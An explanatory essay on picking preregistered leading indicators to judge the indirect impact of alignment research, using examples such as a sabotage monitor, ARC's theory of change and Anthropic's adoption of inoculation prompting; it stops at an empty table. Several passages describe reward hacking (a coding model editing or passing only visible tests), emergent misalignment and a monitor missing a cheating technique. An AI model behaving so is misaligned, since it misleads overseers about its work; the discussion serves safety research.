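# Leading indicators for the indirect impact of alignment research

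## What indirect routes are and why they are hard to check afterwards

Alignment research is technical work on getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend, and on finding out when they do not. Some researchers change how a model learns. Others study the computations inside a trained model (interpretability), test models for dangerous abilities or deception, or look for ways people can supervise a system that knows more than they do. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, covers roughly 70 research agendas and includes some 800 links.

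Alignment research aims to lower the risk that AI systems do serious harm, but hardly anyone can observe whether a given paper has done so. People can observe smaller, earlier events, such as a company mentioning a method in its documentation, a trainee taking a job, or a regulator citing a test. A leading indicator is a sign like these that should appear early if the research is having its effect. Few people have written about how to choose leading indicators for alignment research before a project starts, so most of the methods come from neighbouring fields, especially research evaluation.

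### Direct and indirect routes

An indirect route is a way in which research is expected to reduce AI risk through other people's later choices. Whether a method's route is direct or indirect can depend on who uses it. Suppose a company removes texts about making pathogens from its next model's training data, and the model turns out to know little about the subject. This route is direct, because the method made the company's own model safer and nobody else had to be persuaded. If a university group runs the same experiment on a small model that was never dangerous, the route is indirect, because the experiment lowers risk only if some company reads the paper and filters its own data.

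Indirect routes differ in whose decision they depend on. The rest of this section uses an imaginary example in which a small non-profit builds a monitor, a second AI model that reads what an AI agent does and flags possible sabotage.

- *Developer adoption.* A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models, often called a frontier lab) runs the monitor on its own coding agents.
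- *Use in a safety case.* A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer argues that it would notice sabotage in time, and the group's measured detection rate is part of the evidence.
- *Talent development.* The student who wrote half the code joins a developer's safety team and builds something better there. The monitor itself may be useless by then.
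- *Policy influence.* An official who is drafting guidance on AI agents reads the paper and adds a requirement to monitor them.

The group might reasonably hope for all four at once, as most groups would, but this makes the record much harder to judge. Explaining why requires a few more terms.

### From a hope to something checkable

A theory of change is a written account of the steps by which an activity should lead to its goal. For the monitor and the adoption route, the steps could be that the group publishes its code, an engineer at a developer tries it, the developer uses it on internal agents, the monitor catches an agent that would have done damage, and less damage happens.

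The last step is a lagging outcome, so it comes late. In this case it may never become visible, because success means that an accident does not happen. The middle steps leave traces sooner. For example, a developer might mention the monitor in a system card, the document it publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. That mention would be a leading indicator. The time lag is the time between the end of the research and when the sign appears, and anyone who checks too early will wrongly conclude that a slow route has failed.

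Even a clear sign does not establish what role the group played. The developer may have had its own monitor half built and would have finished it the same month. People can estimate the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the project, but they can never observe it. Evaluators therefore distinguish attribution, a claim about how much of an outcome the project caused, from contribution, the weaker claim that the project was one of the causes. "The developer adopted monitoring because of us" is a strong claim of attribution, and a mention in a system card is far too little evidence for it.

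### Why a story told afterwards proves little

Two years on, the group writes to its funder about what the monitor achieved. It looks for signs along each of the four routes. For adoption alone it might accept a citation in a system card, a similar feature in a developer's product, an invitation to give a talk at the company, a question from one of its engineers, or a reference in a company blog post. Say that each route offers five possible signs of this sort, twenty in all, and that each has a 10% chance of appearing by luck, that is, even if the research moved nobody to do anything that matters. If the signs are independent, the chance that at least one appears is

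1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88.

So a project that changed nothing still has an 88% chance of producing a success story, and every fact in that story can be true. If the group had named one sign beforehand and agreed to be judged on it, the chance of succeeding by luck would have been 10%.

The independence assumption is not very realistic, because a paper that becomes fashionable will collect citations, invitations and job offers together. If the five signs within each route always appeared together, while the four routes stayed independent of one another, the figure would fall to 1 − 0.9^4, about 34%. But assuming exactly twenty signs makes the figure too low, because someone who looks back can also invent a twenty-first sign, or a fifth route, after seeing what turned up.

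How much the funder should learn from such a story depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if the route works than if it does not. If the signs are independent, the probability that at least one of twenty appears is 0.88 even if nothing worked. That probability can't exceed 1 if everything worked, so the ratio is at most 1 / 0.88, or about 1.14. A funder who gave the project a 30% chance of having mattered should therefore move to 33% at most. The single sign that the group named in advance still has a 10% chance of appearing by luck. If we assume for illustration that it has a 50% chance of appearing when the route works, the ratio is 5, and seeing it should move the same funder from 30% to 68%.

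Writing down all twenty signs in advance would not help if any one of them still counted as success. Committing to only a few signs, or to a rule for how many must appear, would help. A funder who received the complete list, including the signs that did not appear, could learn something from it even afterwards. Luck alone should produce about two of the twenty signs, so seven would be hard to dismiss. But letters to funders rarely include the signs that did not appear.

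The 10% is an assumption too. The closest measurable quantity is a base rate, meaning how often an indicator appears for comparable projects, whether or not their routes work. Measuring it requires a list of those projects that includes the forgotten ones. Groups whose monitors had no impact have little reason to write about them, so a search for impact stories will find the successes and overstate how informative an indicator is.

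### What preregistration does, and what changes when the subject is a route

Medical researchers have the same two problems of flexible definitions of success and unreported failures, and their main remedy is preregistration. Mellor, Corker and Whaley, in *Preregistration templates as a new addition to the evidence-based toxicology toolbox*, define it as registering a study's existence before conducting it. Researchers who want to test a hypothesis should also register their methods and analysis plan before they collect data.

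Registering a clinical trial's main outcome in advance lets readers detect outcome switching, in which an article presents a different outcome as the main one. For example, an investigator tests a heart drug and measures deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and days in hospital. Only blood pressure improves, and the article presents the trial as a study of blood pressure. If the investigator had registered deaths as the main outcome, any reader could compare the registry entry with the article and see the switch. A trial that found nothing and was never published would also be visible, as an entry without results. Some countries require registration of clinical trials by law.

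Preregistration is newer in psychology, where it addresses problems with the hypothesis more than with the choice of outcome. A researcher can search a large dataset, find a pattern, and write the article as if they had predicted it. This is called HARKing, "hypothesizing after the results are known", and it can make a chance pattern in one dataset look like support for a theory. Mellor and colleagues accept unplanned exploration of data because it produces new hypotheses, and they warn that strict confirmatory methods waste time on open-ended questions. But they want readers to be able to tell planned work from unplanned work. They are advocates of preregistration (Mellor and Corker work at the Center for Open Science, which promotes it) and cite studies in its favour, though they concede that researchers rarely carry it out perfectly, even in clinical research, where the rules are clear.

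A register entry applies the idea to impact. Before the work starts, the researchers record the project's intended routes, indicators, probabilities and check dates in a dated statement that can't be changed later. One line of the entry for the monitor could read: "By 30 June 2028 at least one frontier developer will report in a system card that it runs our monitor, or a version it credits to us, on its internal agents. Probability: 15%."

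The analogy with trials holds for the choice of outcome and the silence about failures, but not in other respects. A trial investigator decides who gets the drug and when to measure, while the group with the monitor controls neither the developer's decision nor what the developer publishes about it. A trial also has a comparison group to stand in for the counterfactual, whereas the monitor is released once, with nothing to compare against. A registered hypothesis can therefore lead to an estimate of an effect, but a registered route can only lead to a forecast that came true or did not. This is why the entry needs a probability. Whether a single sign forecast at 15% appears is weak evidence of the forecaster's judgment, but thirty such entries begin to show whether a group or a funder understands how its research comes to influence others.

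Research often matters in ways that nobody planned. The monitor's best route to impact may well be an engineer who borrows the dataset and ignores the rest. The group can still claim a route that isn't in its register, but it reports the route as unplanned, as a psychologist would report an exploratory finding, and readers give the claim less weight.

### What alignment researchers already write down

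The field has a public record of theories of change. Arb Research has published its review three years running, and for most agendas the reviewers include a line or short paragraph under that heading. The 2025 edition has 68 such statements, 67 for particular agendas and one general statement for iterative alignment, which means routinely adjusting models through training and prompting. To see how far these statements are from register entries, it is enough to ask whether each one gives an observable sign, such as an event or result that someone outside the project could check, and a date by which to expect it.

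None of the 68 statements has a date, and how many include a checkable sign depends a little on how generously one reads them. Only one includes an act by outsiders that could leave a public trace. It belongs to an agenda on using AI to explain AI, which Arb Research associates with the research group Transluce, and it ends with the words "Get invited to improve lab processes." Another has a clear technical milestone. Researchers working on heuristic explanations, which are formal accounts of why a network behaves as it does, want methods that predict a network's outputs certifiably at least as accurately as sampling those outputs would. This target can be checked, but it doesn't cover who would use the methods. A lenient reader might also count weak-to-strong generalization, which aims to find techniques that beat current ones at supervising a stronger model.

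Other statements include an indirect route but no sign that would show whether it is working. According to the reviewers' summary, capability evaluations are meant to leave frontier labs and regulators "better informed" about which security measures they need. An agenda on mathematical guarantees should make safety cases stronger, with no indication of whose safety cases or how anyone would notice. Several statements don't mention the other people involved at all. Tests for knowledge of biological and chemical weapons, for example, are meant to allow "timely intervention", without specifying who would intervene. These routes are written as though they were direct, but they are indirect because a test changes nothing until somebody acts on the result.

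Judging by this count, an outsider who wants to know in 2028 whether these agendas worked as their theories of change describe will find almost nothing to check them against in the field's most complete public list. The count is not a fair basis for judging the researchers, though. The statements appear to be mostly the reviewers' own summaries, and the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and wanted to help newcomers find their way around. They also deliberately left out policy work, standards and legislation, so policy routes are bound to be scarce. Grant applications may contain dated milestones that the public never sees. Third-party summaries can also be wrong. A commenter writing on behalf of the company AE Studio complained that the entry on its work had listed three papers under titles that did not exist, although the links led to real papers.

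Arb Research lists an investigation of truthfulness in a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI model, among the Transluce agenda's outputs for 2025. A supporter could say that this early access was the invitation the theory of change described. A sceptic could answer that testing a company's model doesn't amount to improving its processes. Both readings fit the wording, and neither reader can show the other to be wrong, because nobody wrote down beforehand which kind of invitation would count, from whom, and by when.

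## Writing a route as checkable steps and choosing the indicators

Vague theories of change are common outside AI safety too. *Impact Evaluation Methodologies and the Challenge of Complexity* (Balaoing-Pelkmans and Capacio, 2026) reviews methods for evaluating development programmes and finds that people rarely turn a theory of change into testable propositions. *How can a research program influence public policy?* (Jensen, Noles and colleagues, 2024) criticises theories of change for research because they are often "armchair exercises" by a few people inside one organisation, who hardly ever revise them.

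### The five parts of a route statement

A researcher can make a route checkable by writing down who will act, what they will do, why, what public trace it will leave, and by when. For the imaginary monitor, "labs will use our work" could become "The team that runs a frontier developer's coding agents will use our monitor on them, because sabotaged code is expensive and the monitor costs less than human review. The developer will name the monitor in a system card by 30 June 2028."

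The actor in each step should be the smallest group that can make the decision. "Labs" is too broad, because a safety researcher who admires a method may have no say over how the company trains its models. If the researcher must first persuade a training team, the route has two steps, and each should be stated separately. The verb should name an act specific enough to check, such as "runs" a piece of software, because almost anything a company does could count as "engaging with" a paper.

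It is easy to leave out why anyone would use a result, since researchers tend to think that a good result is reason enough. Belcher and Hughes, in *Understanding and evaluating the impact of integrated problem-oriented research programmes*, call this belief the trickle-down model, and report that students of research use had recognised by the 1970s that it had largely failed to influence social policy. In agricultural research, their main case, plant breeders produced improved seed that gave high yields on research stations but far lower yields in the fields of smallholders, whose priorities and circumstances it did not fit. Researchers then began to study how farm households make decisions. Similarly, a training method that works on a university's small model may fit a developer's systems poorly.

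Researchers can also start from the actor's reason for wanting an answer. Jensen and colleagues studied a Scottish centre for water research where a public body requests a project before anyone recruits the researchers, so somebody wants the answer from the start. In their survey, at least one respondent reported an impact for 23 of 34 projects. This is encouraging but weak evidence. The survey went to people from 60 projects, the respondents had worked on or with the projects, and some of the paper's authors were programme staff. The study also didn't compare these projects with ones that nobody had requested.

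The trace must be something that an outsider can find and that the actor has some motive or duty to publish. If the trace has not appeared by the date, the step counts as not met rather than still pending.

A researcher can write out the whole route by starting with the act that would reduce risk and working backwards, writing one statement for each earlier act it depends on. The steps may not form a single line. Balaoing-Pelkmans and Capacio point out that intermediate outcomes often reinforce one another instead of following a fixed order. It therefore helps to mark which steps are necessary and which only tend to accompany success.

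### Christiano's answer for the Alignment Research Center

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works mostly on theory, in 2021. Asked for its theory of change in an online Q&A that year, he said the initial projects would look for algorithmic ideas, ideally a whole algorithm, that work well in practice and "can be adopted by labs today". If ARC found them, he was reasonably optimistic that labs would adopt them. ARC would publish the ideas, talk to people at labs, help with implementation, and suggest requests to people who were pressing labs to take alignment seriously. Even if adoption proved hard, he thought the field would be better off with a proposal its members felt good about. Later, he hoped to offer advice that labs might follow to look responsible to employees, funders, civil society or competitors.

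This answer is better than most of the theories of change in Arb Research's review because it includes reasons why a lab might act. But it has no trace or date ("today" describes how ready the ideas should be), and the only actor is "labs". An informal reply doesn't need these details, but a register entry does, so the table below rewrites the answer as an entry, with invented dates and thresholds.

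| Actor and act | Reason | Public trace | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC finishes a training algorithm and tests it on a language model | This is the goal of its initial projects | A paper with code and a comparison with current methods | End of 2022 |
| Researchers at a frontier developer test the algorithm on their own model | It matches their current method and adds at most 5% to the cost of training | A paper or blog post with results | End of 2023 |
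| The developer trains a released model with it | Employees, funders or critics want proof that the company takes alignment seriously | A system card that names the algorithm | End of 2025 |
| Fallback: ten alignment researchers outside ARC recommend one ARC proposal to labs | They want a common request to make | A signed public statement | End of 2023 |

Anyone who writes such a table in 2026 knows what happened next and could pick steps that make ARC look good or bad. So the table can show what an entry looks like, but it can't test Christiano's foresight.

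ARC's later record is mostly relevant to the first row. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, written in 2024, covers all of the Alignment Research Center's most significant publications up to then. The earliest is a report on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows when people cannot check the answer themselves. By 2024 ARC had stopped pursuing most of the approaches in that report. The closest thing to a practical trial came later, when ARC estimated how often small language models would produce certain rare outputs. A method inspired by its theory beat naive sampling (running the model many times and counting) but not red-teaming (searching for inputs that trigger the output). ARC notes that red-teaming can still fail in theory, but a developer already using it would have had little reason to switch.

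In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a narrower goal. According to *Competing with sampling*, it now wants to estimate a network's average output from the network's internal structure, at least as accurately as sampling does with the same computing time. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 post in which one ARC researcher speaks only for himself, reports an algorithm that is more efficient than sampling for a simple type of network, averaged over possible settings of the weights. Trained networks are harder because training builds structure into the weights, and he writes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of that kind. Christiano returned as executive director in 2026, and he says in the comments under his *Returning to ARC* that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard.

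After five years, this agenda has not produced a finished algorithm for developers to adopt. Christiano was optimistic about adoption only if the research succeeded, so this does not show he was wrong. The two developer rows remain untested, and they are not evidence that labs ignore alignment research. A summary such as "no lab adopted it" would make these steps look failed rather than untested.

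The reason in the second row may be a problem even if the research succeeds. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC considers the case where explaining a model takes as much computing time as training it, which would double the cost, and calls this "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". A company with competitors might disagree. If so, the route would fail at the table's 5% limit, and it is better for a team to learn this while still choosing what to work on.

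ARC also housed a project whose work developers did take up. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, began there as ARC Evals. In September 2023 it published a description of responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. It became a separate organisation that December. By February 2025 METR had listed safety policies from eight companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In 2026 it evaluated new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release.

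An early METR page describes the project as "largely siloed from ARC's other work", although Christiano advised it, so METR's success is not evidence for or against the algorithm route in the 2021 theory of change. A supporter of the theory could reasonably reply that the success fits Christiano's other hope, of giving advice on deployment decisions that labs would follow in order to look responsible. Separate entries for the two routes would make clear which one the policies belong to, but not how much METR contributed to them.

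*Returning to ARC* is closer to a register entry. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, which he spells out, before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. If ARC is going to fail, he sees a significant probability that it will find out within 6 to 12 months. He also names a milestone, which is to explain the networks in a collection called AlgZoo. One commenter replied that their own tool already does this. Christiano says that ARC has a fairly precise idea of what "explain" means, but according to both the 2025 and 2026 posts, ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", the property its estimates must have. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the milestone has been met without asking ARC. A team that registers such a milestone should either define the term or name a judge in advance.

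### Outcome mapping: grading signs by how far people have changed

Many weaker signs may appear before the act that matters, and a register entry has room for only a few of them. Outcome mapping, a method from international development, helps to generate and order the candidates. *Outcome Mapping* (Earl, Carden and Smutylo), a manual for development programmes, has a programme list the changes it would "expect to see", "like to see" and "love to see" in each group it works with. The first are early and fairly easy responses, the second show more active involvement, and the third are deep changes in how the group behaves without further prompting. *The Challenges of Assessing Development Impacts* (Earl, Carden and Smutylo, 2001) says the method is original in focusing on the behaviour, relationships and actions of the people a programme works with directly, instead of on products such as policy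 relevance or reduced poverty.

A team might develop a training method against reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring. For example, a coding model might edit the tests meant to check its program. The team hopes to influence the people who train models at a frontier developer. It would expect to see them cite its paper. It would like to see them test the method on their own training environments, which are the tasks and scoring rules a model practises on. It would love to see them use the method in a released model and improve it without the team's help.

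This grading stops a team from filling its entry with facts about itself, such as papers published or talks given. However, the grades reflect how deep and welcome a change would be, not how much an outsider could learn from seeing it. The team might love to see a chief executive praise the method in public, but praise takes little effort and the company may never use the method. Outcome mapping is also meant to help a programme learn, as the manual's subtitle, *Building Learning and Reflection into Development Programs*, suggests. The programme therefore has good reason to revise its list as it goes, whereas a register entry has to stay unchanged.

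### Process tracing: asking what a sign would rule out

Political scientists face a similar difficulty when they try to explain a single event, such as a war or a reform, because they cannot repeat it with one cause removed. In process tracing, they work out what evidence a proposed explanation should have left, then look for it. Bennett, in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014), restates the standard tests in terms of probability.

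An explanation has to pass a *hoop test* to stay in serious contention. If detectives suspect someone of a murder in Glasgow, the suspect must have been in Glasgow that day. Proof that they were in Lisbon almost rules them out, but their presence in Glasgow is only weak evidence of guilt, because many other people were there too. Passing a *smoking-gun test* strongly supports an explanation, but failing it barely weakens the explanation. A witness who sees the suspect holding the weapon over the body provides strong evidence of guilt, but the lack of such a witness hardly helps the suspect, because most murderers are not seen. Weaker evidence, which Bennett calls a straw in the wind, shifts the odds only slightly.

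A sign is a good hoop test for a route if it almost always appears when the route works, and a good smoking gun if it almost never appears when the route fails. Signs with both properties are rare, and they often come too late to count as leading indicators.

Evaluators have already adapted the method from the study of politics to assess programmes. BetterEvaluation's *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* summarises contribution tracing, in which evaluators decide what evidence to look for and then calculate how confident they should be. Its example is a campaign for universal health care in Ghana, which *CDI Practice Paper Annex 10* (2015) also uses to illustrate the steps of process tracing. Befani and Mayne, in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, say that the procedure increases confidence that a programme had an impact but does not measure how large the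 impact was. Likewise, good indicators for alignment research can show that a developer uses a method without showing how much safer it makes anyone.

Evaluators who hope that a programme worked may search hard for smoking guns and neglect the hoop tests that could count against it. They may also confuse missing evidence with contrary evidence. TASO's *Process tracing briefing* recommends distinguishing the two, since missing evidence only limits confidence in an explanation. If a developer publishes no system card, evidence about whether it runs the monitor is missing. If it publishes a detailed list of its monitors and this one is not on it, the route has failed a test. A register entry can specify in advance which omissions count as a failed test.

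### An invented example with numbers

The reward-hacking team can now choose its indicators. Every number in this example is invented. The route works if a frontier developer uses the method in a released model within three years. The team estimates a 40% chance that some developer tries the method, a 50% chance that a trial goes well, and a 50% chance that a successful trial leads to use in a released model in time. Multiplying these gives a prior probability of 10% that the route works.

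Indicator A is a citation of the paper by a developer's researchers within 12 months. The team estimates its probability at 0.9 if the route works and 0.6 if it fails, because researchers at developers cite many papers whose methods they never use. Indicator B is a published report, within the same 12 months, that a developer has tested the method on its own training environments. The team estimates its probability at 0.5 if the route works, because developers leave many tests unpublished, and 0.05 if it fails. The 0.05 is based on the same forecast as the prior, in which the route fails in 90 of every 100 cases. In 30 of those 90, or a third, a developer tries the method but never releases a model trained with it, and the team guesses that a developer would publish 15% of such trials within the 12 months.

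Bayes' rule shows how much each sign should change the team's mind. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the route works divided by the probability that it fails:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio.

A prior of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. If A appears, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 9, or a probability of about 14%. If A does not appear, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, and the probability falls to 2.7%. If B appears, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.05 = 10, and the probability rises to 53%. If B does not appear, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.95, or about 0.53, and the probability falls to 5.5%.

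So A is a moderate hoop test and B a fairly good smoking gun, and an entry needs both kinds. Suppose a funder would end its support if the probability fell below 5% and expand it if the probability rose above 30%. If the funder tracked only A, it could find reason to stop but never to expand. Tracking only B could give it reason to expand but not to stop, because the absence of B would still leave the probability at 5.5%.

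B is more useful than A, even though it is rarer. Across working and failing routes together, A should appear 63% of the time and B only 9.5%, so the team will probably never see B, its best evidence. One common measure of a forecast's quality is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Knowing whether B appeared reduces the expected squared error by about 21%, while knowing whether A appeared reduces it by less than 4%. A team with room for only one indicator should choose B, unless the decision it most needs to inform is whether to stop.

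### Changing the guesses

Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the table uses six sets of guesses to show which conclusions hold when the guesses change. Each entry is the probability that the route works after a given observation.

| Guesses | A appears | A absent | B appears | B absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 2.7% | 53% | 5.5% |
| Prior of 5% | 7.3% | 1.3% | 34% | 2.7% |
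| Prior of 20% | 27% | 5.9% | 71% | 12% |
| Signs more common when the route fails (A 0.8, B 0.15) | 11% | 5.3% | 27% | 6.1% |
| Signs rarer when the route fails (A 0.4, B 0.02) | 20% | 1.8% | 74% | 5.4% |
| Signs rarer when the route works (A 0.75, B 0.3) | 12% | 6.5% | 40% | 7.6% |

B's appearance is much better news than A's in every row. A's appearance is weak evidence because A is common among failed routes, however common it is among working ones. If 60% of failed routes earn a citation, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 / 0.6, because no probability exceeds 1, so seeing a citation can't raise a team's estimate from 10% to more than 16%. Similarly, if half of all working routes never produce B, its absence can't lower the estimate from 10% to less than 5.3%, however rarely failed routes produce it.

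The claim that A is the better reason to stop is less secure. The absence of A lowers the probability more than the absence of B in all six rows, but in three of them the probability stays above 5%, so the funder would not stop. And if A's probability when the route works fell to 0.75 while B's stayed at 0.5, the absence of B would lower the probability more, to 5.5%, compared with 6.5% for the absence of A. A value of 0.75 means that a quarter of working routes get no citation from a developer in the first year, which is plausible if engineers adopt methods without writing papers. The team therefore needs an argument for its estimate of 0.9, and it could get one by checking how developers first mentioned the methods they now use.

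The 53% figure is also fragile because it depends on the 5%, which is the hardest number to estimate. Suppose the team examines 20 comparable methods that no developer ever used and finds a published test for one of them. This would seem to confirm the 5%, but if the true rate were 15%, the team would still have an 18% chance of finding at most one, and B would raise the probability of success only to 27%. Strong evidence always relies on a small probability like this, which takes many cases to measure. The team can say that B would be good news, but it should not tell a funder that B would make success more likely than not.

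### Why the two signs cannot simply be multiplied

If both signs appear, their likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if A and B are independent both among routes that work and among routes that fail. Here they are not, because researchers who publish a test of a method almost always cite the paper it came from. Multiplying the ratios anyway gives 1.5 × 10 = 15 and a probability of 62.5%, which is too high because the citation adds almost no information once the test is published.

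In general, the second ratio has to take account of what the first sign has already shown:

ratio for A and B = ratio for A × P(B if A appeared and the route works) / P(B if A appeared and the route fails).

If A always occurs when B does, the second factor is (0.5 / 0.9) / (0.05 / 0.6), about 6.7. Multiplying this by 1.5 gives 10, the same ratio as for B alone. The table compares the three possible results with the result of simple multiplication.

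| Result | Probability if the route works | Probability if it fails | Updated probability | By simple multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 53% | 62.5% |
| A without B | 0.40 | 0.55 | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.40 | 2.7% | 1.4% |

Simple multiplication makes the team too confident in both directions. The outcome in the middle row, a citation but no published test, will probably be more common than the other two combined. A team that sees it is likely to feel encouraged, although its route is now less likely to work than it was at the start.

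Signs can also be correlated when neither leads to the other, either because of fashion, as with the imaginary monitor, or because a team member has a close friend at a developer. The size of such an effect is also a guess. The safest procedure is to write down probabilities for the combinations of signs, as in the table, before the work starts. Two signs have at most four combinations, but five can have 32, which is too many for anyone to estimate sensibly.

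This is a good reason to keep the list short and choose signs that depend on different kinds of luck. Citations by other academics would rise and fall with fashion, much as A does. A bug report from a developer's engineer about the team's public code would be a better addition, because people rarely report bugs in code they haven't tried to run.

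## Indicators for adoption by developers and use in safety cases

The hypothetical reward-hacking team could watch for only two signs from a developer, a citation and a published test. Real developers give other signs, some much stronger, and a team can rank them by how much each requires of the company.

### From a citation to lasting use

| What the developer does | Where an outsider would see it | What it shows | How it can mislead |
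|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the work | Reference lists in papers, blog posts and system cards | Someone at the company knows about it | The person citing it may have no say over training, or may think the method is poor |
| Tests it internally | A paper or post by the company's staff | The company spent time and computing power on it | Staff may test it on a small model and publish only good results |
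| Uses it in an evaluation | A result in a system card | The method produced a finding about a real product | The finding may have had no effect on the release |
| Trains a released model with it | A system card or risk report | The company trusted it enough to change a product | It may cover a small part of training, alongside many other measures |
| Keeps it for the next model | The same documents for that model | The company still thought it worth having | Staff may keep it out of habit, without checking whether it helps |

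Citing a paper takes one line, whereas adopting a new training method can spoil an expensive training run. Signs of adoption that involve more risk for the developer are therefore less likely to result from luck or politeness. They also tend to appear later, so a team that registers lasting use as its only indicator may wait years to learn anything.

This order suits training methods. Evaluations need a different end point, because training a model on an evaluation ruins the evaluation as a test. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses how much harm the model Claude Mythos Preview might do by acting against its developers' wishes, explains that a model trained on an evaluation might learn to do well on it without behaving better elsewhere. Anthropic therefore keeps public evaluation datasets out of training by using canary strings, which are marker texts placed in such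 files. A better end point for an evaluation is that a developer reports results for successive models and changes a decision because of them.

A company can also use outside work in a form that the researchers would not think to register. Anthropic monitors its models during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. To check that the monitor notices bad data, Anthropic ran a key part of it on datasets from earlier papers about emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely. Anthropic did not name the papers when it described this test, so the researchers who made the datasets could only guess that their work had been useful.

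An entry also has to define how widely a developer must use something for it to count as adopted. In May 2025 Anthropic released its first models with filters that block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company left these filters off in its contractors' chats until April 2026. An outsider who scored "Anthropic uses the filters" as true in 2025 would have been right about the product but would have missed a large amount of unfiltered use by contractors. The imaginary monitoring group should therefore require that the monitor run on, say, most of a developer's internal coding agents.

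### How inoculation prompting works

Few alignment methods have a public record of their path from a research paper to lasting use. One that does is inoculation prompting, in which developers ask the model for an unwanted behaviour during training so that it does not learn that behaviour as a default.

Suppose a company has a set of programming problems with solutions that cheat by passing the one test shown in the problem and failing on anything else. A model trained on these examples learns to write code, but it also learns to cheat. With inoculation prompting, the company trains the model on the same solutions but adds a sentence to each problem asking for code that passes only the visible test. It drops the sentence when people use the model. The model still learns to write code, but it cheats much less when nobody asks it to.

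The likely reason is that the added sentence already accounts for the cheating. If the model would already cheat when asked, an example of cheating on request teaches it little, so training on that example should do little to change how the model behaves without the request.

Two groups published this idea in October 2025 in papers with the same main title. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained small open models in four settings, using the cheating code, restaurant reviews with a misleading link between ambience and rating, maths answers that always agreed with the user, and Reddit replies that were persuasive but abusive. In every setting, well-chosen prompts reduced the unwanted behaviour without much loss of the intended skill. In one coding experiment, with two of the four prompts tried, a model trained only on cheating solutions solved more problems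 correctly than it had before training.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model later answered in English but often still used capitals. Training with an instruction that described the model as malicious and evil greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, and the model still learned the narrow behaviour in each.

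The method needs no new data and no change to the training algorithm, which gives developers a reason to try it. But Wichers and colleagues found that small changes in wording could matter a lot. In the maths setting, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same instruction with "Respond" in place of "Behave". In some cases, the trained models also became more willing to follow harmful instructions. The experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model copies example answers. Developers also need methods for reinforcement learning, where a model can discover its own ways to cheat. In their October 2025 post, Wichers and colleagues mention concurrent work by Azarbal and others that had applied the idea to reinforcement learning.

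### From the papers to Claude

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published research on emergent misalignment caused by reward hacking. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) describes that research as applying inoculation prompting to reward hacking in production reinforcement learning. Even if such an experiment uses the company's real training tasks, it is an internal test, because it doesn't show that any released model was trained with the technique.

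Evidence of adoption in released models comes from Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues how much danger a model poses. In February 2026, its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 listed inoculation prompting among the measures against reward hacking and said the company used it "in our highest-risk settings". In April, Anthropic wrote that it used the method as a "backup mitigation" for Mythos Preview, a more capable model. The method had gone from two papers to continued use in less than six months.

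Neither report shows how much of the training involved the method. A footnote in the February report mentions maths problems with inoculation prompts but does not give their share of the total. The change in wording from "highest-risk settings" to "backup" might mean that Anthropic came to rely on the method less, or that different people wrote the two passages.

The reports also don't show that the method works well. In Anthropic's check, inoculation prompting made the monitor less sensitive, and it missed one cheating technique because an inoculation prompt had described the behaviour as permitted. Africa and Holmes point to another weakness: users can type the training prompt themselves. They trained three open models on examples of harmful advice or odd tastes, using an improved version of inoculation prompting. Where the comparison was informative, typing the prompt produced misaligned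 answers 12 to 32% of the time. The rate was at most 8% with their own variant, which replaces the English prompt with a new token that users cannot type. They also cite a 2026 study which found that inoculation prompting gives only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

### Who was already inside the company

When judging an indirect route, it matters whether the researchers had to persuade anyone outside their own circle. The paper by Wichers and colleagues has eleven authors, two of whom, Fabien Roger and Samuel Marks, worked at Anthropic. The two lead authors were Anthropic Fellows, and according to the post, the research was part of the company's fellowship programme. The others came from ML Alignment and Theory Scholars, Constellation and Redwood Research, which are outside the company.

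Tan and colleagues listed affiliations with University College London, the Center on Long-Term Risk, McGill University and the UK AI Security Institute, but no frontier developer, so their paper is the better example of a purely outside route to adoption. It is hard to tell from the record whether that route worked, because Anthropic had its own version of the idea at the same time. How to divide credit for concurrent discoveries depends on what would have happened without each of them.

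The one trace of the outside paper is the name "inoculation prompting", which Wichers and colleagues credit to Tan and colleagues and which Anthropic uses in its risk reports. This shows that the outsiders contributed to the vocabulary, but Anthropic might have trained its models in exactly the same way under another name. A distinctive name still helps a team trace its work, because anyone can search for it in a system card.

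### The signs they could have registered

The next table shows a hypothetical entry that either group could have written on 1 October 2025. As with the table for ARC, hindsight influenced the choice of signs.

| Sign | Deadline | Result |
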